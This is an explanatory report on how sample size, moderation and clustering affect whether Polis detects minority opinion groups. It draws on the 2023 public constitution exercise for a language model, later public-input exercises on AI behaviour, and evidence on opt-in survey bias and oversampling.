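# Sample size and the detection of minority opinion groups when Polis is used to choose AI principles

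## How Polis turns votes into opinion groups

Polis is an open-source web application for finding out what many people think about a broad question. Participants write short statements and vote on one another's. The software then sorts the voters into groups with similar voting records and looks for statements that every group tends to support. In *Polis*, Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), who include the tool's developers, place it somewhere between a poll with fixed questions and a focus group. Work on Polis began in 2012, and a nonprofit, the Computational Democracy Project, now maintains it. Its users have mostly been governments and civic groups, but in 2023 the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, used it to choose principles for training a language model. About 1,000 Americans took part, each voting on an average of 34 of the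 275 statements.

Polis' *Overview* advertises Polis as a way to gather feedback from large groups "while retaining minority opinions". Ranking statements by total agreement would not do that. If 51% of participants agree with one set of statements and 49% with another, only the majority's statements will appear at the top of the list, as *Representation with Incomplete Votes* (Halpern, Kehne and colleagues, 2022) points out. Polis instead finds the groups first and then looks for agreement across them, so a minority that the software never reports as a group is not protected. How large does a minority have to be, and how different from everyone else, before the software reports it?

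### One participant's path

*It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026) explains the process with a made-up conversation on whether cats or dogs make the better pet. The convener, the body that sets up the conversation, writes opening statements ("seeds") so that the first participants have something to vote on. In the real conversations Gelauff collected, the median convener wrote 23 seeds.

A participant, say Ana, opens a link and sees a card with one statement, "Dogs are more loyal". She can agree, disagree or pass, but she cannot reply to the statement's author. After each vote, the software picks another card semi-randomly, with better odds for statements that are new or that help to place people relative to one another. This is called routing. Ana can stop whenever she likes, and her votes count even if she has seen only a fraction of the cards. Most people stop early. In Gelauff's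 study, the median participant cast 28 votes in a first visit of about four minutes, and only 8.5% of participants could be shown to have returned for a second.

If none of the cards expresses her view, Ana can write her own in under 140 characters, and Polis automatically records her as agreeing with it. Few participants do this. The Computational Democracy Project's *FAQ* puts the ratio of voters to authors at roughly ten to one. At that rate, a small group of thirty like-minded people would include about three who write anything.

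The convener's moderation policy then determines when other participants can see Ana's statement. Under strict moderation, they see it only after the convener accepts it. Under permissive moderation, they can see it immediately, and the convener may remove it later. Of the 115 conversations whose policy Gelauff could establish, 59 used strict moderation. The Computational Democracy Project's *Moderation* advises rejecting spam and duplicates, and splitting statements that contain more than one idea, because nobody can tell which idea a voter agreed with. Participants are not told what happened to the statements they submitted.

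Moderation is sensible, and it can remove many statements. In a 2015 Taiwanese conversation about the ride-hailing company Uber, described by Small and colleagues, participants wrote nearly 200 statements. The facilitators kept 98, cutting those that were unclear, irrelevant or already covered by another statement. Deciding whether a statement is already covered takes judgement, and a convener who does not know a minority well could easily mistake its particular complaint for a clumsy version of a common one. Statements that arrive near the end are a smaller problem. They collect few votes, so the Computational Democracy Project's *Closing Commenting Early* suggests that conveners stop taking new statements partway through and invite everybody back to vote.

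### The vote matrix and what the software does with it

Polis puts the votes into a table called the vote matrix, with one row per participant and one column per statement. Here is an invented one for the pet conversation, with six people and five statements. Agree is +1, disagree is −1 and pass is 0. A dash means the person never voted on the statement.

| | Dogs are more loyal | Dogs are more social | Cats require less care | Rabbits are undervalued | No pet belongs in a small flat |
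|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | +1 | +1 | −1 | – | −1 |
| Ben | +1 | +1 | – | −1 | +1 |
| Carla | +1 | – | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Dev | −1 | −1 | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| Eva | −1 | – | +1 | −1 | – |
| Femi | – | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 |

Two groups are visible by eye. Ana, Ben and Carla prefer dogs, and the other three prefer cats. Polis has to find such groups among hundreds or thousands of participants, and it does so in four steps.

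The software first fills in each missing vote with the average of the votes that other people cast on the same statement. Ben never voted on "Cats require less care". Three people agreed with it and two disagreed, so the software enters the average, +0.2, for Ben. But the two who disagreed are the other dog people, and Ben would probably have disagreed too. Grossi (2026), in *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation*, calls the method arguably crude and objects on democratic grounds that it attributes attitudes to people who never expressed them. In the toy table, 6 of the 30 cells are empty, but with 34 votes per person on 275 statements, nearly nine in ten cells are empty.

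Each person's row of votes is a point in a space with one dimension per statement, so five statements give five dimensions and 275 give 275. Polis then uses principal component analysis, a standard technique, to reduce the space to two dimensions while keeping as much of the spread between people as possible. This produces the opinion map, on which people who vote alike tend to appear close together.

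The software then clusters the points on the map using k-means, which places a fixed number of centres and assigns each person to the nearest one. Polis tries from two to five groups and keeps the number that fits best. Grossi notes that k-means minimises total distance, so some people may end up in a cluster whose centre is far from them. The Computational Democracy Project's *Opinion Groups* describes k-means as "very limited in the kinds of patterns it can find" compared with newer techniques, but also as predictable and easy to interpret.

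Finally, Polis scores each statement. It estimates the share of each group that agrees and multiplies these shares to get a score called group-aware consensus. It uses a second score to find the statements that best distinguish each group from the rest.

Before these steps, Polis normally drops anyone who has cast fewer than seven votes, because they would otherwise clump in the middle of the map. The six pet owners all cast fewer than seven, but the software makes an exception for very small conversations. Small and colleagues admit that the number seven is somewhat arbitrary. In the Uber conversation, the filter reduced the number of participants from close to 2,000 to 1,238. Across Gelauff's conversations, a quarter of participants cast six votes or fewer in their first visit.

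The Computational Democracy Project's *Opinion Group* allows the term "opinion group" to mean either a cluster produced by an algorithm or a hypothetical "real world" type of opinion behind people's votes. Here it always means the cluster. A minority is a set of people who exist whether or not any software identifies them, and detection means that the software reports such a minority as a separate opinion group.

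### What Polis was built for, and how many people it needs

Polis had its first large test in Taiwan, where civic technologists wanted to understand big crowds without moderating the long, nested threads of an ordinary forum. A conversation about Uber brought together taxi drivers, Uber drivers, passengers and the general public. The software found two groups, one for Uber and one against, and statements with broad support in both, such as that drivers should carry liability insurance. Polis is arguably best at showing a crowd its main division and then some common ground, which it can do without identifying every smaller group.

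Small and colleagues give "a lower bound of dozens of people and tens of comments" and say that results generally improve as more people take part. The Computational Democracy Project reports that Polis has been used with 40 to 40,000 people. In its FAQ, the project says that the largest conversation had over 33,000 participants and argues that this is more than enough, with random sampling, "to sample any size population".

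These figures concern whether a conversation as a whole produces something useful, and they give no minimum size for a group within it. In a conversation of 60 people, which is comfortably above the lower bound, a 5% minority is three people. There is little reason to expect a clustering method to find them, and the developers do not promise that it will. Among 1,000 people, the same minority is 50, and whether that is enough depends on how they vote and which statements they see.

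### How large real conversations are

Until recently, nobody had compared the outputs of many Polis conversations. There is no public index of them, partly because anyone can run the software on their own server. Gelauff searched the web and digital archives for conversations whose conveners had published the data, and found 329 exported sets of votes. After removing duplicates and a few demonstrations, and adding one conversation recovered from a spreadsheet, Gelauff had 271. Gelauff then dropped 94 that had fewer than 100 voters, 50 that had no single clear period of voting, and eight that looked unreliable or needed to be set aside. The remaining 119 conversations contain about 6.5 million votes cast within their voting periods.

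| | Median of the 119 conversations | Middle half | 2023 exercise on AI principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 332 | 176 to 552 | about 1,000 |
| Statements | 128 | 73 to 262 | 275 |
| Votes per participant | 32.5 | 25.4 to 51.3 | 34 |

The exercise on AI principles was thus large by Polis standards, in both people and statements, but each person voted about the usual number of times. Gelauff estimates that a conversation with 10% more statements gets only about 2% more votes from each participant. The median participant voted on 93% of the available statements in conversations where the convener let in few new ones, and on 15% in open-ended conversations. In the AI exercise, the figure was about 12% (34 votes per participant on 275 statements), so its vote matrix was sparse even for an open-ended conversation.

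These are the best available figures for what is typical, but they cover only the conversations that Gelauff could find, and one Slovak organisation ran 22 of the 119. The 100-voter cutoff raises the medians, since small conversations are evidently common. Participants are counted by browser cookie, so a person who clears cookies and comes back counts twice. The exports preserve the final state of a conversation but almost no record of when the convener accepted or rejected a statement, so Gelauff had to infer what each participant could have seen. These limitations matter little for a rough idea of size but more for claims about why people vote as they do, and Gelauff avoids causal claims.

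### Two kinds of minority, and four conditions

Minorities of the same size can look very different in a vote matrix. Suppose 30 of 1,000 people in the pet conversation keep rabbits, and this small minority votes alike, and differently from everyone else, on dozens of statements about noise, space, vets and children.

The members of a dispersed minority share a position on one or a few statements but otherwise vote like various other people. The Uber conversation seems to have contained one. Small and colleagues noticed from the map that the participants most strongly opposed to regulation tended to be either firmly for Uber or firmly against it, which put them on opposite sides of the main division. Ben and Dev, who both think that no pet belongs in a small flat, are a smaller example.

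For Polis to take account of a minority as a group, four conditions have to hold.

1. Members of the minority must be in the sample. A group that makes up 3% of the population will supply about 30 of 1,000 participants on average, provided that recruitment reaches its members as well as it reaches everyone else.

2. They must vote on the statements that matter, meaning those on which they differ from other people. Someone has to write these statements and the convener has to let them in. Routing then has to bring them to enough of the minority's members, each of whom will see perhaps an eighth of the total.

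3. The software must separate them as a group. Their votes have to pull them away from the others on a map with only two dimensions, and the clustering has to give them a centre of their own instead of leaving them at the edge of a larger group.

4. They must affect the score. Each opinion group contributes one factor to group-aware consensus, whatever its size, so 30 people who form a group can sink a statement that they reject. If the same 30 sit undetected inside a group of 500, they can move that group's share of agreement by about six percentage points.

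A larger sample helps a small minority meet the first two conditions, and probably the third. It helps a dispersed minority much less. A thousand more participants would include more people like Ben and Dev, but the software would still place them in different groups because they disagree on nearly everything else.

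## Who took part in choosing AI principles, and what was chosen

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked members of the American public to write rules for a chatbot. Anthropic trains its language model, Claude, partly with Constitutional AI, a method in which developers write a list of principles, called a constitution. A grader model picks which of two possible answers better fits a given principle, and the model in training learns from these choices. Anthropic employees had written the existing list of 58 principles, drawing some from the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes what happened when members of the public supplied the principles instead.

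### The participants

The survey company PureSpectrum recruited 1,002 US adults to match the adult population in age, gender, income and geography. The researchers could not match the sample on race because PureSpectrum did not track it. Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) calls the sample "roughly representative".

According to Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI*, the blog post that preceded the paper, the team considered other ways of recruiting people, such as starting with affinity groups like Black in AI and LatinX in AI and letting their members bring in others. That would have made the sample less representative of the country, but it might well have included more people from some minorities.

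Two screening questions limited participation to people who had discussed generative AI or ChatGPT with friends or family in the past month and had read news about it in the past four months. In pilots without this screen, people were confused and some submitted gibberish. Huang and colleagues assumed that the screen would not bias the sample too much, because 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023. But many people who had heard of ChatGPT had not both discussed it and read about it recently, so the screen probably excluded many more than the 42% who had not heard of it. Matching the sample on age and income does not correct for this exclusion.

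### From 1,127 statements to 275

Participants voted on proposed rules in a modified version of Polis. The main change was that they had to cast 30 votes before writing a statement, or vote on every statement if there were fewer than 30. This reduced duplicates and nonsense, but once there were 30 statements, someone who stopped after 20 votes could not add one, however unusual their view. Even so, participants contributed 1,127 statements, more than one per person on average. An ordinary Polis conversation has roughly one author for every ten voters.

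The 1,002 participants cast 38,252 votes, an average of about 38 each. Huang and colleagues give the average as 34, possibly because they divided by the number of statements (1,127) instead of the number of participants. The discrepancy matters little here, since even 38 votes would cover only 14% of the final statements.

The conveners wrote 21 seed statements after finding in pilots that people without examples proposed rules that were out of scope. They adapted seven from Anthropic's constitution and made some of the others deliberately contentious, on subjects such as free speech and historical injustice. Nine of the seeds, including one saying that the AI should not be threatening or aggressive, are recognisable in the final list of principles, either almost word for word or merged with similar statements from participants. Given this overlap, Huang and colleagues seem too quick to conclude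 that the seeds were unlikely to have made a material difference to the outcome. Their reason is that only the first few voters were especially likely to see them.

The Collective Intelligence Project moderated the statements alone, using criteria it had set in advance with Anthropic. It removed statements that were hateful, nonsensical, duplicated, irrelevant or impossible to implement through training. Where it could, it reworded a statement instead of deleting it, changing "Never sexually harass" to "The AI should never sexually harass users", for example. It deleted "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model could not report anything.

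Only 275 statements remained after the deletions, about a quarter of those submitted. In the Taiwanese conversation about Uber, the facilitators had kept about half. Many of the deletions must have been easy, but Anthropic acknowledges that reasonable people could disagree about some of them. One deleted statement proposed barring people with a criminal record from using AI. The researchers published the data from before and after processing, so readers can check whether a minority's concerns were deleted.

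### Two opinion groups

Polis sorted the participants into two opinion groups, with 708 people in Group A and 386 in Group B. That is 1,094 people, 92 more than the reported sample of 1,002. According to Anthropic's post, the published picture shows the raw data, before the team removed invalid participants. If everyone else stayed in the same group, Group B had between 294 and 386 of the 1,002 valid participants, or 29% to 39%.

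The smaller of the two groups still contained about a third of the sample, so any minority of 50 or 100 people could affect the scores only as part of a much larger group, or split between the two groups.

### Where the cut-off came from

The team ranked the statements by group-aware consensus, which Polis calculates from the share of each group that agrees with a statement. The scores ranged from 0.04 to 0.96, with a mean of 0.64 and a median of 0.70. The ranking had no built-in cutoff, so the team chose to match the number of distinct ideas in Anthropic's own constitution, which was 95 by their count. Two people independently split the public's statements into ideas, settled their disagreements, and went down the ranking until they also had 95.

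This put the cut-off at 0.723. With two groups, a statement reaches that score if about 85% of each group agrees with it (0.85 × 0.85 is about 0.72).

Anthropic matched the number of ideas because it knew its training method worked with a constitution of about that length and density, and it did not want to risk the method failing with a different one during the experiment. The figure of 0.723 therefore doesn't reflect a view about how much agreement a principle should have. If Anthropic's employees had written a longer constitution, the public's would have included more contested statements. The median statement only just missed being included, so modest errors in the estimated shares could have changed which statements got in.

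Huang and colleagues mention that they could have kept every statement and used the higher-scoring ones more often in training. A statement that one group disliked would then have had some influence instead of none.

Three people next merged similar statements. Twelve statements about honesty and accuracy became eight, and three about disability became one. Merging gives a concern that only a few people raised about as much space as one that participants raised many times. Anthropic concedes that keeping the duplicates would in some sense have preserved majority opinion better, and says it is not sure it made the right choice. Finally, the team rewrote each statement as an instruction to the grader model, so "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". The finished public constitution had 75 principles.

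### What got in and what did not

About half of the concepts in the public constitution also appear in Anthropic's. The public put more emphasis on objectivity, balance and accessibility, and described behaviour it wanted more often than behaviour it wanted to prevent. Some of the principles are very vague, for example one is to choose the response with "the most good qualities", and another the most "acceptable" one. It is much easier to get 85% of two groups to agree to such principles than to specific ones, and Huang and colleagues point out that people may agree on a principle but disagree about how to apply it.

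The published examples of excluded statements fall into two sets. The first contains four statements that had little support overall. Under these, the AI would not be trained on the principles of diversity, equity and inclusion, would not give advice, would have emotions, and would be a minister of religion.

Two other statements divided the opinion groups. Under one, the AI would put the common good above individual preferences or rights. Under the other, it would put personal responsibility and individual liberty above collective welfare. The conveners had written both as seed statements, which gave participants something to disagree about, but the scoring then removed them.

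Three seed statements dealt directly with people who might expect to be outvoted: the AI should prioritise the needs of marginalised communities, correct historical injustices, and respect non-Western perspectives. None of the three appears among the 75 principles. But the list does include a principle, built from three separate statements, that responses should be "understanding of, adaptable, accessible, and flexible to people with disabilities".

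Majorities can therefore adopt a concern that matters mostly to a minority, even if the minority does not form an opinion group. This is presumably more likely when other people give up little by agreeing. Making a chatbot accessible takes nothing away from anyone else, whereas "prioritize" implies that somebody comes second. It is unknown how disabled participants voted, because Huang and colleagues did not break the results down by demographic group. They wanted to protect participants' privacy and avoid claiming that the results represented any particular group.

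Participants mostly agreed with one another. The median statement scored 0.25 on a polarisation index, where 0 means everyone voted the same way and 1 means votes were split equally between agreement and disagreement. Huang and colleagues suggest that public participation could "potentially transcend partisan divides" and that low polarisation makes subgroups less likely to reject the principles. But the index pools all voters, so a small group's dissent barely changes it.

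They acknowledge that the sample was small and entirely American, and that participants could not discuss the statements with one another. They also note that the method gave no extra weight to principles people cared about more and did not specify how the model should handle conflicts between principles.

### What the public's principles did to a model

The researchers trained two small models that differed only in their constitution, one with the public's principles and the other with Anthropic's. The public's model and Anthropic's scored about the same on general knowledge (72.3% and 72.4%, respectively) and school mathematics (85.6% and 85.2%). Human raters found them about equally helpful and rated Anthropic's more harmless, though that difference was barely significant.

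The clearest difference was in social bias. On a test of whether a model relies on stereotypes when a question doesn't include enough information to answer it, the public's model was less biased in all nine categories, with one of the largest improvements in the disability category. Anthropic describes the overall difference as clear but small. On another test, the public's model matched Americans' answers slightly less closely, whatever their political leaning, probably because it declined to give an opinion more often.

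None of these tests measures whether a model follows its 75 principles. Anthropic thinks it was probably a mistake to train both models on the same set of prompts, since some of the public's principles may not have been relevant to any of those prompts. A minority's concern could get through moderation, scoring and merging, and then have almost no effect because no training prompt involved it.

Anthropic's *The Claude 3 Model Family*, which describes the models the company announced in March 2024, says that their constitution included one additional principle from the public exercise, asking Claude to be understanding of and accessible to people with disabilities. Anthropic had published most of the other principles in May 2023. This principle about a minority was therefore the only direct contribution of the 1,002 participants to the released constitution.

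In January 2026, Anthropic published a much longer, 84-page constitution, which it treats as the final authority on how Claude should behave. Harvard Gazette's *One effort to safeguard humanity* (2026) reports that the company consulted more than a dozen outside reviewers on it, including a California judge and a Vatican official. A few chosen reviewers can explain an objection at length, which Polis participants cannot do, but their comments don't show how many other people share it.

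### Later exercises on AI behaviour

Several organisations have since asked large numbers of people how AI should behave, but most did not use Polis. In Recursive Public, another 2023 project, vTaiwan used Polis for a discussion of AI governance and tried using language models to map the groups and points of consensus.

Meta instead held a Community Forum on the principles that should guide chatbots. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2024) reported the results, and the Behavioural Insights Team analysed a sample of the discussions. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey about the Model Spec, the company's document on how its models should behave. In a follow-up, *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) asked the same participants what a good answer should contain.

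The Collective Intelligence Project moved from Polis to the Remesh platform for a series of international consultations, introduced in *Global Dialogues*. Its annual review, *Democracy and AI*, covers the 2025 rounds and a separate American exercise on political bias. The largest study of individual preferences is *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026).

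None of the exercises in this table used Polis, except possibly the American one on political bias, whose platform the review does not name.

| Exercise | Participants | Method | Treatment of subgroups | Use of the results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's forum, reported in 2024 | More than 1,500 in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the US | Video discussion in small groups, with opinions recorded before and after | Compared users of chatbots with non-users | Recommendations to technology companies |
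| OpenAI, 2025 | About 1,000 in 19 countries | Ranking four answers to each prompt | Looked for preferences shared across the whole crowd | Changes to the Model Spec |
| Global Dialogues, 2025 | More than 10,000 in over 70 countries, across six rounds | Online deliberation on Remesh | Stratified sampling, and bridging | Evaluations and policy work by partners |
| US exercise on political bias, 2025 | About 1,000 | Deliberation | Compared liberals, moderates and conservatives | 400 test prompts and 107 criteria |
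| Hitzig and colleagues, 2026 | OpenAI's participants, then 982 in a validation study | Rating and writing criteria for good answers | Kept conflicting criteria in one version, removed them in another | Public dataset |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2026 | 15,000 in five countries | Choosing between answers | Representative national samples | Public dataset of 233,319 comparisons |

Most of these exercises compared groups defined in advance, such as liberals and conservatives, whereas Polis tries to identify groups from the votes. A group defined in advance can be seen in the results even when its members don't vote alike, provided that enough of them take part and the convener thinks to ask about it. In Meta's forum, non-users were much less willing than users to accept offensive chatbots, and such gaps generally narrowed after discussion. Participants talked in groups of ten, according to Stanford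 CDDRL's *Navigating the Future of AI*, so a member of a 5% minority would often have been the only one in their group, though they could argue their case themselves.

OpenAI did the least to look for minority opinion groups in its survey. Participants ranked answers to between 5 and 20 prompts each, and a reasoning model ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec. The rankings agreed about 80% of the time. That average could mean that everyone occasionally disagreed with the Spec, or that most people rarely did and a smaller group constantly did. OpenAI concentrated on preferences that participants shared and left their disagreements to future research. It adopted some of the proposed changes, postponed others and rejected the rest for reasons of principle or feasibility. It did not check the final wording with participants. OpenAI has since said that it is still investing in this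 kind of public feedback.

*CoVal* is more relevant to minority opinions because the researchers published two versions of the result. The full version keeps about 15 criteria per prompt, including contradictory ones. The core version keeps at most four criteria, which must be highly rated and compatible with each other. Hitzig and colleagues say the core version "often reflects the biases of dominant perspectives" among the participants.

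The full version gives surprisingly high weight to criteria that only one person rated. To score an answer with it, the researchers multiply each criterion's average rating by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. A criterion that one participant wrote and nobody else saw therefore counts half as much as one that 16 people rated equally highly. But only about 17 people worked on each prompt. If prompts went to people at random, about 42% of them would have had nobody from a 5% minority (0.95 to the power of 17).

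A plain Polis vote doesn't record how strongly a participant feels about a statement. Inclusive.AI, one of the teams that OpenAI funded to experiment with public input, gave participants tokens to distribute among statements, so they could put more weight on the ones they cared about. OpenAI also reports that many of the teams found public opinion changing frequently, sometimes from one day to the next. This complicates any process that builds a constitution from one set of votes.

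Global Dialogues has the widest reach and includes the most discussion of minorities. The Collective Intelligence Project, which runs it, combines bridging with stratified sampling, which recruits set numbers of people from different parts of the population. The Project says that this captures "both majority signals and minority concerns". Its partners, including Meta, the AI company Cohere and the British and American AI safety institutes, used the findings to test their assumptions and plan evaluations. The Project also says that its evaluation tool influenced the tuning of models in 2025, but it doesn't name any of the models.

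The ten thousand participants were spread over six rounds, an average of about 1,700 per round. If each round had reached 70 countries equally, that would be 24 people per country, and a 5% minority within one country would be about one person. The study by Zhang and colleagues covered five countries but averaged 3,000 people in each, enough to include about 150 members of a minority that size.

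## Whether a small minority is in the sample at all

Suppose that 5% of American adults share an unusual set of views about AI. A random sample of 1,000 adults will contain 50 of them on average, and about 95% of such samples will contain between 37 and 64. For a minority of 1%, the average is 10 and the range is 5 to 16.

### Counting the members

These figures come from the binomial distribution. If a sample has n participants and the minority's share of the population is p, the chance that the sample contains exactly k members is

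C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k people out of n. Adding up the results for k = 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 gives the chance of fewer than five members. Five is an arbitrary threshold and a low one, since hardly anybody would call four people an opinion group. Each cell below gives the expected number of members, with the chance of fewer than five in brackets.

| Minority's share of the population | Sample of 300 | Sample of 1,000 | Sample of 3,000 | Sample of 10,000 |
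|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3 (82%) | 10 (3%) | 30 (under 0.1%) | 100 (under 0.1%) |
| 3% | 9 (5%) | 30 (under 0.1%) | 90 (under 0.1%) | 300 (under 0.1%) |
| 5% | 15 (under 0.1%) | 50 (under 0.1%) | 150 (under 0.1%) | 500 (under 0.1%) |
| 10% | 30 (under 0.1%) | 100 (under 0.1%) | 300 (under 0.1%) | 1,000 (under 0.1%) |

A random sample of 1,000 will almost never miss a minority of 3% or more. Ordinary Polis conversations are more likely to miss a small minority. The median conversation in Gelauff's collection had 332 participants, so a 1% minority would typically supply three or four of them.

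### How little a few members reveal

Even 50 members in the sample give only a rough estimate of what the minority thinks. Pollsters usually quote a margin of error of about 3 percentage points for a sample of 1,000, meaning that 95% of random samples would give a result within 3 points of the truth. The margin is 1.96 × √(s(1 − s)/n), where s is the share of people who agree and n is the number of people sampled. For a subgroup, n counts only its members in the sample. When opinion is evenly split, which is when the margin is widest, it is about 14 points either way with 50 members and about 31 with 10, although the formula is only rough for so few people.

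If 60% of the 50 members agree with a statement, the true figure for the minority could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 74%. This range assumes that all 50 voted on the statement, which rarely happens in Polis. Pew Research Center, in *When surveying small populations, some approaches are more inclusive than others*, names Muslims and Korean Americans as groups too small for reliable estimates from a US national sample of 1,000. Reducing the margin of error to 3 points would take about 20,000 participants for a 5% minority and about 100,000 for a 1% minority.

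Polis can still find a group when the margin of error on one statement is wide, because it compares people across many statements. The margin matters more for the score. Suppose 85% of a minority supports a statement, and the minority forms an opinion group of 50 in the sample. Support within that group could easily come out at 75% or 95%. With a cut-off like the one in the 2023 exercise, that difference could decide whether the statement becomes a principle.

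### Why real samples do worse

The binomial formula assumes that members of the minority are as likely to take part as anyone else. If members of a 3% minority are half as likely, a sample of 1,000 will contain about 15 of them instead of 30. A larger sample would contain more, but still only half as many as it should.

Most large online exercises use opt-in samples of people who signed up for surveys or clicked on an advertisement, often for a small reward. The 2023 exercise recruited its participants through PureSpectrum, which offers access to many opt-in panels. In *Opt-in Online Research*, a talk to American pollsters, Langer (2026) complained that PureSpectrum and its competitor Cint list hundreds of panels with no visible details of how they were created or are managed. Langer also described software that asks people a few questions and sends them to whichever survey needs them. If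 beer drinkers go to a survey about beer, the next survey in the queue will contain no beer drinkers, and its organisers will probably never know.

Quotas are the usual remedy, but a sample that matches the country can still contain small groups that don't match the real ones. A recruiter who fills fixed numbers of places by age and income will get the right number of 25-year-olds, but those 25-year-olds may be unusually fond of technology or short of money. Weighting, which counts some respondents as more than one person and others as less, has the same problem. Soler, in *The issue with analyzing small groups in large-N surveys*, tested this on the Cooperative Election Study, a very large American survey with weights that match the adult population on age, race, education and past vote, among other things. With these weights, 48% of federal employees in the survey had voted Democratic.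 When Soler also matched the federal employees to official figures on their own age, sex, race, education and region, the figure rose to 57%.

Opt-in panels also mostly reach people who are often online and speak English, according to Pew Research Center. An immigrant who reads little English might have strong views on how a chatbot should treat other languages but no way to express them. Screening questions about AI, like those in the 2023 exercise, can exclude more people, and may well exclude someone who avoids AI on principle.

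A bigger sample doesn't fix any of these problems. *Unrepresentative big surveys* (Bradley 2021) describes two online surveys that tracked the share of American adults who had received a first dose of a COVID-19 vaccine. In May 2021, a survey run with Facebook, which collected about 250,000 responses a week, overestimated that share by 17 percentage points. A Census Bureau survey, which collected about 75,000 responses every two weeks, overestimated it by 14 points.

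A formula in Elliott's *Introduction to Sampling and Weighting* shows why adding people to a large biased sample does little to improve its accuracy. A biased sample of n people is about as accurate as an unbiased random sample of n/(1 + nb²), where b is the bias divided by the standard deviation of the answers. On an evenly split question the standard deviation is 0.5, so a bias of 5 percentage points makes b equal to 0.1. A biased sample of 1,000 people is then about as accurate as an unbiased random sample of 91, and increasing it to 10,000 people raises that figure only to about 99.

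### Evidence from opt-in surveys

The best evidence on small groups in opt-in samples comes from Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels*, which compared six online surveys from 2021, each of about 5,000 American adults. Three used opt-in samples, with quotas for age by gender, race and ethnicity, and education. The other three used panels recruited by post from random home addresses. Compared with 28 figures from government and other reliable sources, the opt-in samples were wrong by 5.8 percentage points on average and the random panels by 2.6.

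Pew Research Center's *Comparing Two Types of Online Survey Samples* found a much wider gap for some subgroups, using the 25 measures that had figures for each subgroup.

| Group | Average error, opt-in samples | Average error, random panels |
|---|---|---|
| Adults aged 18 to 29 | 11.2 points | 3.6 points |
| Hispanic adults | 10.8 points | 3.6 points |

For people aged 65 and over, the opt-in samples were nearly as accurate as the random panels, with an average error of 2.6 points. All three random panels overestimated turnout in the 2020 election by 8 or 9 points, presumably because people who vote are more willing to join a panel. The measures were facts such as employment and receipt of food stamps, so the errors might be smaller or larger for opinions about AI, which no official source records.

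Many of the errors came from false answers. In the opt-in samples, 8% of all respondents answered "Yes" to at least 10 of 16 yes/no questions, compared with about 1% in the random panels. Between 6% and 9% said they had received at least three of four government benefits in the past year, which is true of 0.1% of American adults. The people giving false answers seem to be trying to earn the reward with as little effort as possible. They disproportionately claim to be young or Hispanic, perhaps because they expect this to qualify them for more surveys. Kennedy, Mercer and Lau (2024), in *Exploring the assumption that commercial online nonprobability survey respondents are answering in good faith*, point out that weighting depends on people describing themselves truthfully. Giving more weight to the Hispanic respondents in a sample will make the estimates less accurate if many of them are not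 Hispanic.

False answers can also make a rare opinion look common. In December 2023, an opt-in poll reported that 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. When Pew Research Center put the same question to its own randomly recruited panel a month later, the figure was 3% (*Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results*). A convener who relied on the opt-in poll would have thought this minority was several times its real size.

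These studies used ordinary questionnaires, so it is uncertain how much this affects Polis. But if 8% of 1,000 participants agreed with everything, those 80 people would outnumber the 50 members of a real 5% minority, and their votes would be more alike. They would also raise the apparent support for almost every statement. The team behind the 2023 exercise did remove invalid participants.

Bogus respondents are hard to remove reliably. *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026) reports a test of three methods on 11,114 opt-in respondents in November 2024. The first was a set of trap questions, such as whether the respondent had visited the International Space Station (10% said they had). Removing the 18% of respondents caught by these questions cut the share who said "Yes" to at least 10 of 15 other questions from 7% to 1%. An automated screening service worked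 about as well but would have removed nearly half the sample, and Mercer could not tell how many of those people were genuine.

The third method was to match names and addresses to a national voter file. This removed 64% of the sample and made the answers worse, since the 51% who refused to give their details were mostly genuine. This would be a particularly bad way to check participants in a conversation about AI, because people who won't give their name and address to a survey company are likely to care more about privacy than others, and may want a chatbot to follow different rules.

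AI-generated responses have added to the difficulty since 2023. Langer cites Westwood and Frederick (2026), who found that AI had produced 4.4% of the responses in one well-regarded panel and considered this a lower bound. At that rate, AI would produce the responses of 44 participants in a sample of 1,000.

A convener who buys a sample may be unable to check any of this. In 2024, the polling company YouGov ran surveys for the Bible Society that seemed to show young Britons returning to church. NatCen's *No revival in sight* reports that YouGov later said the research was flawed because of apparently fraudulent responses. According to Langer, the Bible Society had no access to the systems YouGov used to detect such responses and had to take YouGov's word that they were working.

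### Oversampling

The standard way to learn more about a small group is to recruit more of its members than a proportional sample would include. Pew Research Center's *Oversampling is used to study small groups, not bias poll results* describes two telephone surveys from 2016. The first reached 291 Hispanic adults among 2,254 respondents. The second deliberately included more, 543 among 2,245, which reduced the margin of error for Hispanic adults from about 5.7 points to 4.2.

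Hispanic adults then made up 24% of the sample but 15% of the population. To correct this, analysts give each respondent a weight equal to their group's share of the population divided by its share of the sample. Each Hispanic respondent counted as about 0.62 of a person (15/24) and each other respondent as about 1.12 (85/76). Results for the whole country then reflect each group's share of the population, while results for Hispanic adults still draw on all 543.

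Unequal weights make the overall results somewhat less precise, as if the sample were smaller. A standard approximation for the effective sample size is the square of the sum of the weights, divided by the sum of the squared weights. The table applies this formula to a sample of 1,000 from a population in which each minority makes up 5%.

| Design | Members of each minority | Margin for each minority | Effective size of whole sample | Margin for whole sample |
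|---|---|---|---|---|
| No oversampling | 50 | 14 points | 1,000 | 3.1 points |
| One minority raised to 200 | 200 | 7 points | 877 | 3.3 points |
| Four minorities raised to 200 each | 200 | 7 points | 308 | 5.6 points |

Oversampling one minority makes the overall results only slightly less precise, but oversampling four makes them much less precise because it leaves only 200 places for the other 80% of the population.

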